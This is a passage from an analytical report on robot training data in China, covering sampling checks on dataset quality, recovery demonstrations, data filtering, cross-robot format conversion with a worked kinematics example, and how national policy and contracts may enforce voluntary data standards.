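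0.98<sup>148</sup> ≈ 0.0503

0.98<sup>149</sup> ≈ 0.0493

So the buyer must check 149 random episodes and find no faults. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. At 20 seconds each, the episodes last about 50 minutes in total, so a reviewer could watch each one twice in under two hours.

The plan can fail batches that are better than the buyer requires. A batch with 1% faulty episodes has only a 0.99<sup>149</sup>, or about 22%, chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, a seller would need to keep faults to roughly one episode in 2,900. The buyer could get the same protection and fail fewer good batches by deciding beforehand to check 236 episodes and accept up to one fault. Adding more episodes only after finding a fault would not give the same protection.

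The calculation assumes reviewers notice every fault. If they miss a fifth, a batch with 2% faulty episodes looks like one with 1.6%, and the buyer needs 186 clean episodes instead of 149.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole batch, because faults often come in groups. For example, a loose camera can spoil one robot's recordings for an afternoon. If a seller supplies 149 episodes from one good day, they show very little about the rest of the batch.

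Pass rates from earlier deliveries don't replace such a check. 胡 reported a rate of more than 95% for the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, but almost 5% could still have failed, and the rate depends on what the customer counted as a fault.

### Why sound recordings can teach little

A dataset can do well on all four qualities and still be mostly redundant. For example, 10,000 recordings of a robot putting the same cup on the same shelf from the same starting point could have no missing frames, synchronized clocks and correct labels, and be only a week old. But the policy would learn almost nothing new after the first few hundred recordings. Yao Maoqing of Maniformer similarly says in 摩根商研所's column that a million hours of one task may have little training value, and that hours measure production capacity rather than quality.

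Accurately recorded data can be poor for training for reasons other than repetition. An operator may reach for a cup by an awkward route because the headset hides part of the table. The sensors record that route perfectly, and the policy copies it. A task may also be so easy that existing policies already do it well, or the instruction may leave out something the operator knew, such as which of two cups to pick up.

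*具身智能数据评测方法* scores how evenly a dataset covers different objects, settings, viewpoints and actions. To score difficulty, evaluators try each task with five existing policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, and count how many succeed. They then check whether the dataset's tasks range from easy to hard.

This goes further than checking files, but it measures how hard the tasks are for existing policies, not what a new policy would learn from the recordings. A task that all five policies fail may be a valuable challenge, or it may have a bad instruction. The association plans to update the five policies every six months, which is necessary because a task hard for one version may be trivial for the next. But scores from different versions would then not be comparable.

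People in the industry disagree about what good data are. Cai Zhenhui, founder of the data-equipment company 华睿智普, told 陈 and 操 that good data should show clear movements, suit different robots and models, and ideally come from real settings. His company sells equipment for recording in factories, so it has a commercial interest in the last criterion. Analysts quoted by 中财网 stress how well the data match the robot's body, whether force and touch data are complete, and how precisely the sensors are synchronised. Xia Hualin of the Beijing centre told 胡 that there is no settled definition, and that the most valuable data make a model work well in each setting.

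Xia's definition is the best of these because it refers to the result. But a buyer can't apply it before training a policy, and the result depends on the model and the robot as well as the data. CAICT reports that some training grounds don't do enough training and testing with the data they produce, and leave it to their customers to use it. Those sites may detect a corrupt file within a day but not learn that a dataset is useless until the customer doesn't buy again.

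### Failures and recoveries

A recording is faulty if it misrepresents what happened, for example by labelling a dropped cup a success. A recording of a robot dropping a cup can still be good if the images, forces and commands are correct and the attempt is labelled a failure.

Failures matter in training data because a trained policy makes small errors that a skilled operator doesn't. Suppose every demonstration shows the gripper approaching a cup along a neat path. If the robot drifts 2 cm to the left, it reaches a position that isn't in its training data, and its next movement may take it further away. A recording in which an operator starts 2 cm too far left and corrects the approach gives the policy an example of how to recover.

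A simple calculation shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose a policy makes 8 decisions a second, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the task. Over two minutes it makes 960 decisions, and its chance of finishing is:

0.999<sup>960</sup> ≈ 38%

If the policy learns to recover from half of these mistakes, the chance rises to 0.9995<sup>960</sup>, or about 62%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones are not, but recovery still tends to help more in longer tasks.

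Xiong told 陈 and 操 that high-quality data include all kinds of abnormal data, which are hard to simulate fully. Buyers in Beijing have begun to ask for abnormal data. In the June list, requests for data on warehouse work, electronics assembly, fabric handling and several other tasks include labels for success or failure. The warehouse request also covers types of abnormal parcel, and the electronics request also covers misalignment and types of defect.

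When a recording contains a mistake followed by a recovery, a policy that simply copies its training data should copy only the recovery, so someone has to mark where the recovery begins. Other methods can also learn from the mistake. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model partly on recordings of robots working on their own, with movements that ranged from good to poor, and CAICT says this improved the model's performance on tasks.

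Contracts can discourage sellers from keeping failed attempts. The March request mentions 2% faulty data but doesn't specify whether a dropped cup counts as faulty. If it does, the seller has a reason to delete every failed attempt, including those with a useful recovery. A better contract would limit faulty records and separately require a set number of correctly labelled failures.

### Whether filtering improves the robot

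CAICT says some training grounds remove only recordings in which collection failed completely and keep clumsy movements, while others remove everything that departs from the operating instructions. The important question is which practice produces a better control policy for the robot.

Some evidence suggests that correcting demonstrations helps. Shi and colleagues raised their robots' scores by correcting for differences in operators' speed, without discarding the slower operators' work. This is evidence that inconsistent movements are harmful, but it is weaker evidence for deleting them, because deletion also removes anything else robots could learn from those episodes.

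The same team's scaling curve, with its exponent of −0.08, suggests how much deletion might cost. Removing a random half of the data would increase the distance from a perfect score by:

2<sup>0.08</sup> − 1 ≈ 6%

So a filter that removes the worse half of the data would need to improve quality only modestly to be worthwhile. In a more extreme case, 81% of one arm's data in RoboMIND failed a check by Alibaba's Qwen team. Keeping only the remaining 19% would increase the distance by about 14% if the deleted episodes were as good as the rest. They were worse, so the increase would probably be smaller. These figures are rough because the curve describes varied data for pretraining. Deleting half of 100 demonstrations of a new task could do much more damage.

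A company can test its own filter by training one policy on all the episodes, a second on the episodes the filter keeps, and a third on a random selection of the same size as the second. Comparing the second and third shows whether the filter picks better episodes, and comparing the first and second shows whether the filtered dataset beats the full one. The company should test the policies from varied starting positions, because a filter that keeps only the smoothest demonstrations may remove those that show how to recover from a mistake, and the resulting policy may still do well on an easy test.

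### Testing policies instead of files

China also has a standard, YD/T 6770-2026, for testing what robots can do. It sets out how to arrange the test environment, build a library of tasks, run the tests and calculate the results, both in simulation and on real robots, according to 郭's article *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (Economic Information Daily, 2026). The standard doesn't rate datasets, but a buyer could use such a test to compare two of them by training the same model on each, with the same robot, tasks and training settings.

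Between 20 September and 26 October 2026, CAICT's laboratory tested 7 open models on 7 industrial tasks with 3 kinds of robot, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院人工智能所发布具身智能基准测试工业场景专项评测结果* (2026). The laboratory ran 3,234 rounds on real robots, an average of 22 for each of the 147 combinations of model, task and robot.

If a round is one attempt, 22 rounds give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate on a task. For a policy that succeeds in 11, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 69%. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so the results can still separate strong models from weak ones. A buyer would need about 390 attempts with each of two policies to detect reliably that a better dataset raises success on one task from 50% to 60%. At a minute per attempt, including putting the cup back, that would take 13 hours of robot time, not counting training.

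A test on a robot also does little to explain a bad result. If the policy keeps missing the cup, the cause could be a slow camera clock, wrong labels, too few starting positions or a poor choice of model. A file check can identify the exact episode and sensor.

Buyers therefore have good reason to both inspect the data and test a policy trained on it, starting with inspection because it is cheaper. Software can check every file, and a reviewer can inspect a random sample by hand. The buyer can then train a policy on a small part of the data before ordering thousands of hours. If a small company can't afford hundreds of attempts with the trained policy, even 20 or 30 would show whether the dataset is almost useless for training, though not which of two decent datasets is better.

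## Making data usable on different robots

Data from one robot often don't work on another because many of the numbers only make sense for the body that produced them. Engineers can convert joint angles into hand positions, which transfer better, but the conversion requires an accurate description of the robot and loses some information. Training one policy on data from many robots has improved performance on robots with few recordings of their own, but reduced it on some others. An early standard is therefore easier to justify for descriptions of data than for a single movement format.

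### Why the numbers don't carry over

Suppose a company buys recordings of one robot putting a cup on a shelf and uses them to train another. Any of these differences can spoil the result:

| Difference | In the cup task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | One arm has six joints, the other seven | The list of angles has the wrong length |
| Hands | One robot has a gripper, the other has fingers | Most finger joints get no command |
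| Cameras | One camera is on the head, the other on the chest | The cup appears in a different part of the image |
| Units | The elbow is at 62 degrees, but the software expects radians | It reads the angle as almost ten full turns |
| Coordinate frames | A positive number means left on one robot and right on the other | The arm reaches to the wrong side |
| Control rates | "Move 1 cm" comes 10 times a second on one robot and 50 on the other | The hand moves five times too fast |

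CAICT reports that a model trained on one dataset performs much worse on a different type of robot. It points to differences in the type, precision and sampling rate of the sensors.

Even recordings from the same type of robot may not match. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from X Square Robot, describes public datasets that use different axis directions and rotation formats for the same type of robot. The datasets also differ in which gripper value means open.

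### The same grasp with two arms

Take two simple robot arms that move only up, down, forwards and backwards. Each has a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist, and their grippers are identical. To grasp a cup, both must hold the gripper level, with its mount 45 cm in front of the shoulder and 26 cm above it.

Forward kinematics is the calculation of a hand's position from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's parts. For an upper arm of length *a* and a forearm of length *b*:

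*x* = *a* cos θ<sub>1</sub> + *b* cos(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>)

*y* = *a* sin θ<sub>1</sub> + *b* sin(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>)

Here *x* is the distance in front of the shoulder and *y* is the height above it. The shoulder angle θ<sub>1</sub> is measured from the horizontal, and the elbow angle θ<sub>2</sub> is negative when the forearm bends down. The gripper is level when all three joint angles add up to zero.

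| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| Forearm | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| Shoulder | 60° | 58° |
| Elbow | −60° | −76° |
| Wrist | 0° | 18° |
| Forward distance, *x* | 15 + 30 = 45 cm | 21 + 24 = 45 cm |
| Height, *y* | 26 + 0 = 26 cm | 34 − 8 = 26 cm |

Both arms make the same grasp, but their elbow angles differ by 16 degrees. If arm B copied arm A's angles, its gripper would be level and 45 cm forward, but almost 35 cm up, so it would close on air about 9 cm above the right place.

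A dataset that stores the hand's position avoids this mistake. Arm B's software can use inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that put its own hand in that position.

But the hand position doesn't show where the elbow was. Arm A's elbow is 26 cm above its shoulder and arm B's is 34 cm above, so arm B would hit a shelf 30 cm above its shoulder, while arm A would fit under it. Arm B could also reach the cup with its elbow low, at joint angles of about 2°, 76° and −78°, but then it might hit the table. A policy trained only on hand positions can't learn which elbow position to choose. The conversion also discards the load on each motor, which depends on the shape of the arm. A dataset should therefore keep the original joint readings alongside the converted data.

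Real arms usually have six or seven joints and move in three dimensions. Software does the same calculation for them, using a file that lists each part's length and how each joint turns. Many robots have such a file in a format called URDF (Unified Robot Description Format).

The calculation also helps find errors. If arm B's maker counts a downward bend as positive, the dataset holds 76° for the elbow instead of −76°. The formula then puts the gripper mount 4 cm in front of the shoulder and 52 cm above it. A recorded hand position of 45 cm forward and 26 cm up would reveal the error. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes running this check with each robot's URDF file. The team found that datasets can use different joint-angle conventions for the same robot model. It corrected many of the mismatches, such as hand positions that were off by a constant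 distance, instead of deleting the recordings.

### Hands and coordinate frames

Grippers need a conversion of their own. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) turns the distance *d* between a person's thumb and index finger into a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open):

*g* = (*d* − *d*<sub>closed</sub>) ÷ (*d*<sub>open</sub> − *d*<sub>closed</sub>)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. This lets a person and a robot share one scale, but a value on it doesn't give the actual width. A gripper that opens to 10 cm holds a 7 cm cup at *g* = 0.7. At the same value, a gripper that opens to 8 cm would close to 5.6 cm, which could crush a paper cup. The receiving robot needs the original gripper's range to work out the width.

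A hand position also needs a reference point. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that datasets record hand positions relative to the robot's base, a camera, the hand itself or a fixed point in the room. If a hand moves 10 cm forwards, its position relative to the base changes by 10 cm along one axis. Relative to a camera tilted 45 degrees down, the same hand moves about 7 cm further away and about 7 cm towards the top of the image.

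The Qwen team measures hand movements relative to the camera, so that movements that look alike get similar numbers. This makes sense for a policy that works from images. But converting an existing dataset requires knowing where its camera was, and a dataset without that calibration data may be impossible to convert accurately.

### What the existing formats cover

A standard can fix the file format so that software can open the data. It can also fix the meaning of each field, such as the unit and positive direction of an elbow angle. Otherwise, two files that open in the same program could still record the same movement with opposite signs. The standard can also require a description of the robot's body.

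RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets) and LeRobot, from the AI company Hugging Face, are widely used formats for robot data. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, converted 60 datasets from 34 laboratories to RLDS. They chose it partly because it accepts data from robots with different cameras and types of movement. The shared format made the collection easy to load, but they didn't align the coordinate frames, and some numbers stood for positions and others for speeds. They warn that the same numbers could make different robots move very differently.

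The Shanghai AI industry association (SAIAS) dealt more with what the data means in T/SAIAS 018-2024, *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (2024), and drafted a revision in 2025. Later that year, China announced dataset standards for humanoid robots at the Pujiang Innovation Forum. Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2025), which summarizes a People's Daily report, describes common rules for collecting, labelling and storing data.

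| | File format | Meaning of fields | Robot's body |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLDS | Files that training software can load in parallel | Each dataset keeps its own | No common description |
| LeRobot | Tables for readings, video files for images | Named fields, without common units or axes | A label for the type of robot |
| T/SAIAS 018-2024 | JSON (a text format) or a database for body data | Four coordinate frames and a list of metadata | Type of robot and joint positions |
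| 2025 draft revision | Recommends support for LeRobot, HDF5 and other common formats | Revised coordinate frames | Maker, model and hand; files on the arms and tools, or a URDF file |
| Pujiang standards | Common storage rules | Common labelling rules | Not reported |

Even a single format can have several versions. *ABot-M0* (2026) combined six public collections that were in LeRobot v2, LeRobot v3, RLDS and formats of their own. It had to convert the files, translate instructions, and move some instructions that were attached to the wrong images.

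The Shanghai guidelines usefully require calibration data, including each sensor's position, but parts of the text seem better suited to cars. The control commands are steering, acceleration, braking and movement, and the origin of the body's coordinate frame is the centre of the rear or front axle. A humanoid has no axle to measure from. On a wheeled robot, one company could choose the rear axle and another the front, so both could follow the guidelines and still measure from points half a metre apart.

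The 2024 guidelines also have the body's *x*-axis pointing forwards, *y* to the right and *z* up. The draft revision points *y* to the left instead, which gives the right-handed frame that most robot software uses. A cup 10 cm to the robot's left is at *y* = −10 under the guidelines and *y* = +10 under the draft, so anyone combining data from both has to know which version each company followed. The draft keeps the axles, and its metadata list still sets no unit for joint angles.

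The Pujiang announcement included a platform called DOME for processing and checking data, and the first certification of a humanoid robot dataset by China's national robot testing centre. A certificate could reassure buyers, but its usefulness depends on the rules applied, and Chinascope gives no field definitions. The standards may be final versions of the association's two April 2025 drafts on the format and quality of humanoid datasets, because they cover similar topics and the forum takes place in Shanghai.

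International work is at an earlier stage. CAICT reports that a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union began working towards a unified data format in February 2026.

### Open X-Embodiment and the first large mixtures

The Open X-Embodiment collection had more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, covering 527 skills. O'Neill and colleagues trained policies on data from nine types of robot arm, then tested them in 3,600 trials on six robots. The policies output seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

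Mixing helped most where data were scarce. RT-1-X, a small policy trained on the mixture, beat the dataset creators' own methods on four of five small datasets. Its average success rate was 50% higher than theirs, in relative terms.

The same small policy did worse on robots that already had plenty of data:

| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, mixed data | RT-2-X, larger model, mixed data |
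|---|---|---|---|
| Google robot, six skills | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design, so the drop from 92% to 73% came from the change in data. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to learn so much varied data. This is plausible, because the larger RT-2-X did not show the same drop. But RT-2-X also learned from web images and text, so its results don't isolate the effect of size.

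A fairer test of mixing compared two versions of the large model on the Google robot, using tasks that required skills found in the WidowX data but not in the Google robot's own. The version trained without data from other robots succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, and the version trained on the mixture in 75.8%. Removing the WidowX data from the mixture lowered the success rate to 42.8%, which is good evidence that the Google robot had learned skills from the WidowX recordings. But with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the two versions did about equally well, at 62% and 61%.

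### What later experiments found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show more clearly when mixing robot types in training helps. *H-Zero* (2025) trained walking policies in 8,192 simulated environments, divided equally among several types of robot. Policies trained on more types did better on robots they had never controlled, particularly when the training robots differed in shape.

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that pooling data did harm in a similar setting. Its policies learned from fixed recordings, many of which showed poor movements. On average, one policy trained on all the robots' data did worse than separate policies for each robot. The Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 and the Badger, all four-legged, gained substantially from pooling. Two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1, lost a lot, and the data contained few robots like them. The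 harm did not appear when the mixed recordings came from expert policies, or when each robot learned from its own poor data. So pooled data needs quality checks as well as a common format, and pooling may harm unusual robots most.

Adding recordings of people to a robot's training data can also make it perform worse. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods of doing this often did worse than training on robot data alone. Its own method uses human movements selectively and improved results on all five test tasks, with larger gains where the robot could follow the movements more closely.

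*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) varied the camera position, the shape of the hand and the robot's appearance. It found that matched demonstrations, such as two robots doing the same task in the same scene, helped more than adding varied data, especially when the robots had different hands. Two training grounds could produce matched demonstrations by agreeing on a few shared tasks, without needing identical robots.

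*SPACE* (2026) shows how a company with a new robot might use older data. For tasks with a bottle, a cup and a doll, it combined 20 demonstrations from a Franka FR3 arm with 250 from a UR5 arm. Training drew equally from both sets, so each Franka demonstration counted about 12 times as much as one from the UR5. It also replaced the UR5's joint readings with zeros, because the same readings would mean something different on the Franka. Compatible data can still give poor results if the robot runs the trained policy badly. In a separate test with data from hand-held grippers, the robot succeeded only 5% of the time when it carried out 16 planned actions before looking again.

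The Qwen team trained a policy on much more data, about 38,100 hours. The team argues that companies must align data from different robots before adding more, or the recordings will interfere with one another. Its policy came first in RoboChallenge, a public test of robot models, with a relative improvement of 20%, and the team also tested it on four types of real robot. This is encouraging, but the policy differed from its rivals in design and training data as well as in alignment. About 65% of the training hours were synthetic, made by redrawing 1,933 hours of human video with 15 pairs of robot arms.

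Data from one type of robot may also be enough. Shi and colleagues found that a model pretrained on good data from a single type could adapt efficiently to others, and they consider this a competitive alternative to pretraining on many types. Pooling data may therefore bring little benefit to a large company with thousands of identical robots, while a small company with 20 demonstrations has much more to gain.

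### The case for an early standard

Without a standard, each company has to convert everyone else's data. If ten companies use ten formats and all want to exchange data, they need 10 × 9 = 90 one-way converters. With a common format, each company needs one program to export data and one to import it, or 20 in total.

Developers are already repeating this work. The Qwen team, *ABot-M0* and *SWAM* (2026) each cleaned data from the same four Chinese sources: AgiBot World, RoboMIND, RoboCOIN and Galaxea. A standard could have spared them much of the conversion, though they would still have had to remove bad recordings.

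Many companies are reluctant to exchange data, which limits the saving. A standard would still help a company that buys recordings from several suppliers or replaces its own robots.

### The case for waiting

Research could soon make a detailed standard out of date. CAICT says that the technical approach to embodied AI has not settled, and the formats used to represent movement are an example. The robot control policies of 2023 used seven numbers for one arm. *SWAM* uses 16 for two arms, and the Qwen team uses 80, with room for joint angles and the fingers of two hands. If a standard had required the seven-number format in 2023, it could not have covered a second arm.

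Some researchers are also reducing their need for recorded movements. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) uses videos of people, robots and simulations to infer "latent actions", which are learned codes for what changed between one image and the next. It still uses recorded movements where they are reliable.

T/SAIAS 018-2024 is an example of fixing details too early. The original guidelines listed six cameras for a recording robot, with their positions, resolutions and fields of view. The draft revision deletes the list and lets companies choose cameras to suit the task. It also relaxes the timing tolerance for laser scanners from 10 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. The guidelines are voluntary, so the mistakes probably cost companies little. A standard that buyers wrote into contracts could have left suppliers with equipment they didn't need.

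### Standardising descriptions first

A possible compromise is to standardise how companies describe their data, and leave them free to choose sensors and training methods. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends that datasets record their coordinate conventions, calibration and control modes. For the cup task, a useful minimum would be:

- the unit, zero point and positive direction of each joint
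- the lengths and joint axes of the arm, for example in a URDF file
- the reference point for each hand position
- the position and lens calibration of each camera
- whether a command sets a position, a speed or a force, and how often the robot receives one
- the width of the gripper when open and when closed

This approach works with quite different methods. The Qwen team converts its sources to a common format. *REKI* (2026) leaves most of its sources in their original conventions, converts only the rotations, and gives the model a separate input stage for each type of data. Both methods require knowing what the original numbers mean. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes several other models that handle differences between robots internally, and warns that standardised data alone can't remove those differences.

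However, companies can describe their data wrongly, so the standard should include tests such as comparing calculated hand positions with recorded ones. Buyers would still have to convert the data, although software could do much of this automatically if every description used the same fields. Some fields would not apply to every recording, since one made by a person with a hand-held gripper has no robot joints to describe.

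Requirements to describe a dataset could also grow into requirements to use certain equipment. For example, requiring depth images in every dataset would exclude recordings from ordinary cameras. The standard could instead require companies to record whether a dataset includes depth images and, if so, how accurate they are.

The compromise seems better than either fixing everything now or waiting for research to settle. It would save less than a single format for movements but be much less likely to become obsolete. The NDA did not explain its phrase "at an appropriate time", which is compatible with both this approach and a longer wait. Waiting has a drawback, because training grounds are already recording on a large scale. Engineers can convert a well-described recording to a new format years later, but they may never recover a camera position that nobody wrote down.

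## How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies start to follow a voluntary standard when someone they depend on, such as a funder or customer, requires it. In June 2026 the NDA published a plan that encourages public bodies to require standards for datasets in general. Buyers of robot data already set their own limits, and a national test centre has certified humanoid datasets. It is less clear how often public money depends on meeting a standard for robot data.

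### The June plan for industry datasets

The NDA dated the final plan 3 June and released it on 8 June in a notice instructing provincial data authorities to carry it out. The plan defines a high-quality industry dataset as a processed collection of data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that improves the models' performance.

The plan has six actions:

| Action | Main measures |
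|---|---|
| Strengthening foundations and expanding capacity | Build datasets in 19 established sectors and five newer fields, including embodied AI |
| Tackling bottlenecks in annotation | Combine labelling by AI models with human checks, involve subject experts, add pilot zones |
| Improving quality and efficiency | Develop national standards, test datasets, recognise the results nationwide |
| Enabling industrial applications | Match suppliers with users, pick out successful projects as examples |
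| Enhancing management services | Run a national dataset catalogue, develop rules on data rights and ethics |
| Unlocking the value of data | Encourage trading, loans secured on datasets, and purchases by public bodies |

For embodied AI, the NDA wants faster work on recordings from real robots, covering physical interaction, perception of the surroundings and control of movement. It also encourages simulation and synthetic data to increase the supply. It sets no amount for either.

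The targets for the end of 2028 have no numbers. The National Data Administration (NDA) wants "a number of" datasets that users have tested in practice, along with model applications, leading data companies, trained specialists, tools and standards. The NDA's earlier *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), issued with 16 other bodies, set numerical targets of more than 300 model applications by the end of 2026, growth in the data industry of over 20% a year, and a doubling of data trading. Targets without numbers give officials less reason to inflate a count, but they make it hard to tell in 2029 whether the plan has worked.

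The National Data Administration promises to speed up work on national standards for the format, types, annotation and quality testing of datasets. It wants public bodies to cite these standards in industrial policy, government procurement and tenders, and to use inspection and testing to get companies to apply them. The standards would remain legally voluntary, but companies may have to follow them to win public contracts.

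### What changed from the April draft

The clause on procurement and tenders is new. The April draft only asked people to try out the standards and put them into practice, without naming a way to make companies do so. The new clause is probably the most important change for robot data, because it could allow a future TC609 standard to be written into public contracts.

The NDA also removed the draft's warning to regions setting up data-labelling zones not to rush in together and to prevent low-level duplicate construction. The final text keeps a milder request to develop the zones in an orderly way that suits local conditions.

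The definition of a high-quality dataset also narrowed. The draft counted improvements to models, software agents and "smart terminal devices", which could include robots. The final version mentions only models. An evaluator could therefore approve a dataset because it lowers a model's prediction error on stored recordings, without running a robot. The NDA may not have intended this, and a later standard for robot data could easily correct it.

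Other additions include support for groups of companies that build datasets together under a lead company, and a promise to study problems raised by synthetic data.

### Five ways to apply pressure

| Method | Who decides | What they check | Use for robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | The ministry or local government that pays | The application, and sometimes its use of standards | Local governments support training grounds, but it is unclear whether they require a data standard |
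| Purchases by public bodies and state firms | The buyer | Bids, then the delivered data | Wuxi is building an industrial dataset to GB/Z 218.1, according to Huawei Cloud |
| Acceptance tests | Buyer and seller | A delivery against agreed limits | Buyers already set numerical limits |
| Certification | A certification body, if the seller applies | The dataset against the body's rules | First reported in 2025 |
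| Instructions to local data authorities | The NDA, then each province | Local progress in building datasets | The June plan names embodied AI as a field |

These methods can reinforce one another. For example, a city could require a certificate in a tender, and the winning company could then demand the same certificate from its suppliers.

### Public funding and purchases

If a city offers 2 million yuan towards a collection of robot recordings from kitchens, it can reject every applicant whose data fail YD/T 6771, the industry standard on dataset quality, or it can give applicants five points out of a hundred for passing. Rejecting those that fail makes the standard compulsory for anyone who wants the money. If passing only earns points, a company could ignore the standard and still win by offering a low price.

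Shanghai has used a third approach for datasets in general. In a call for pilot projects, the Shanghai Data Bureau lists the testing of standards, including those on format, classification and quality evaluation, among its selection criteria. Experts review the applications and may question applicants or visit the site. Projects recommended by a district data bureau or a city department get priority. Testing whether the standards work would also be a sensible first step for the new documents on robot data.

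Companies may face funders that prefer different standards. *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing* (Tang, 2026) describes separate MIIT pilots for industry datasets, which work through leading manufacturers, industrial clusters and cities. A factory that records its robots might qualify for both these pilots and the NDA's programme. If MIIT cited YD/T 6771 and the NDA cited a later standard from TC609, the factory could have to test the same recordings twice.

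The NDA also wants government bodies, state firms and AI model companies to set an example by buying data, and to budget for it. In the April draft, it asked local governments to arrange money to buy data products and encouraged them to set up special funds, but named no sum. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the plan as state aid of an unspecified kind. This seems fair, since the NDA wants public bodies to pay but leaves the amount and method open.

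A state purchase of data helps robot developers only if the buyer knows what it needs. An office with no robots could buy thousands of hours of recordings to meet a spending target and never train anything on them. A state firm that wants robots in its warehouses has a much better reason to check the data.

### The role of China National Data Group

China National Data Group, a new state firm, could become a large customer, although its plans are still general. It opened on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city area south of Beijing. According to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026), the group will develop data resources, support AI and help the data industry grow. At the opening, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang asked it to build data infrastructure faster.

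The State Council and the Xiong'an authorities set up the group together with the three big state telecoms companies and the two main power-grid companies. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, used to be a deputy head of the NDA. This may make it easier for the group to work with the agency, but the group seems to have no publicly stated role in robot data.

The group could buy recordings, host them or connect the systems of companies that trade them. It could also require sellers to follow a TC609 standard, which would matter a great deal if the group became a major buyer. These are only possibilities for now, and they give a robot company no reason to change its files.

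### Acceptance tests in contracts

A private contract can make a voluntary standard binding on a buyer and seller without government action. They agree on a test, and the buyer can refuse the data or pay less if the data fails. In Beijing's published requests for datasets, some buyers of robot data already set limits on timing errors and faulty recordings.

Some requirements have no numerical threshold. An entry in Beijing's March list requires recordings of teleoperated robots with no missing video frames, consistent, fast and accurate movements, and varied surroundings. Software can count missing frames, but two reviewers might disagree about whether a movement is fast enough. A standard could give the parties a common test, such as a maximum time for each task or a minimum number of different rooms.

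Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, told Yicai (第一财经) that companies have no common standard for judging the data they build or buy for industry models. He said the data varies in completeness and accuracy, which hurts the models and wastes training resources. CAICT led the drafting of YD/T 6771, so it has an interest in making this argument, but robot makers also complain about uneven data.

A seller can also bind itself to a voluntary standard by publicly declaring that its product follows it. Under the Standardization Law, the product must then meet the standard's technical requirements, and the company can face civil liability if it doesn't. A data company that advertises compliance with YD/T 6771 takes on this obligation. A buyer still needs to ask which version of the dataset the company tested and what pass mark it used.

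### The first certified humanoid datasets

In October 2025 the People's Daily reported China's first product certification for humanoid robot datasets. The National Robot Testing and Evaluation Center issued it under the CR (China Robot) scheme, according to Chinascope. The scheme is voluntary and first applied to robots themselves.

The certification shows that a national centre is willing to judge a dataset as a product. It came before both GB/Z 218.1 and YD/T 6771, so it is not evidence that the data meet the final text of either. Chinascope's summary does not identify the datasets' owners or the tests they passed.

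A certificate for a robot model remains useful as long as the factory keeps making the same robot, but a certified dataset may grow every week. If the centre certifies 1,000 hours and the owner later adds 9,000, the centre has examined only a tenth of what the next customer buys. The certificate could include a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The customer could then check which recordings the certificate covers.

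The NDA wants test results to be accepted across China, under the slogan "one test, mutual recognition nationwide". Organisations would use the same test plan and tools, so a seller with customers in ten provinces would not have to pay for ten tests. Mutual recognition also requires competent testers, and the 2024 guide to data standards set a goal of training independent assessors and building a platform for trying out standards by the end of 2026.

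### Local authorities and lead companies

The NDA's instructions to provincial data authorities affect which projects local officials support and what those officials report, though they do not bind companies directly. A national dataset platform began a trial on 29 April 2026. Hoffman (2026) explains in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that officials use it to manage catalogues and monitor dataset construction, while suppliers can publish and evaluate datasets and users can search for them.

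Hoffman argues that the June plan also serves the Communist Party's social and political control, partly because the authorities can trace and potentially access data in such systems. Her examples mostly concern social credit and public security, so the argument is weaker for recordings of robot arms. But the official idea of quality includes a political requirement that data have a "correct" viewpoint. This requirement is irrelevant to joint angles but could matter for spoken instructions or videos of people at home.

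On 28 October the NDA met with lead companies (链主), the firms that organise a supply chain, to discuss industry datasets. 东方财富网 reports that the meeting called for demand to determine supply, use to drive the construction of datasets, and evaluation to raise their quality. A priority was finding out what data AI developers need. The companies were to start with their own needs and then identify those of other firms in their supply chains.

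In a warehouse, the operator could list the parcels that its robots drop, and a training ground could record robots handling those parcels. The operator would run the control policy trained on those recordings for a month, then order more recordings of the parcels its robots still dropped. This is a better way to plan than asking for another 10,000 hours of unspecified data. However, a lead company will put its own robots first, and a small company with an unusual robot hand may find little data it can use.

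The rule is a principle, not a legal requirement, and it will change little if local officials keep judging projects by the size of their datasets.

### Counting hours and petabytes

The National Data Administration's public progress figures count datasets and storage. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives their total volume as more than 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, over 60% more than three months earlier. A year before, the official totals were about 35,000 datasets and 400 petabytes, according to Hoffman, so the number of datasets had more than tripled and their volume had nearly quadrupled. Neither figure measures how much the data improved any model.

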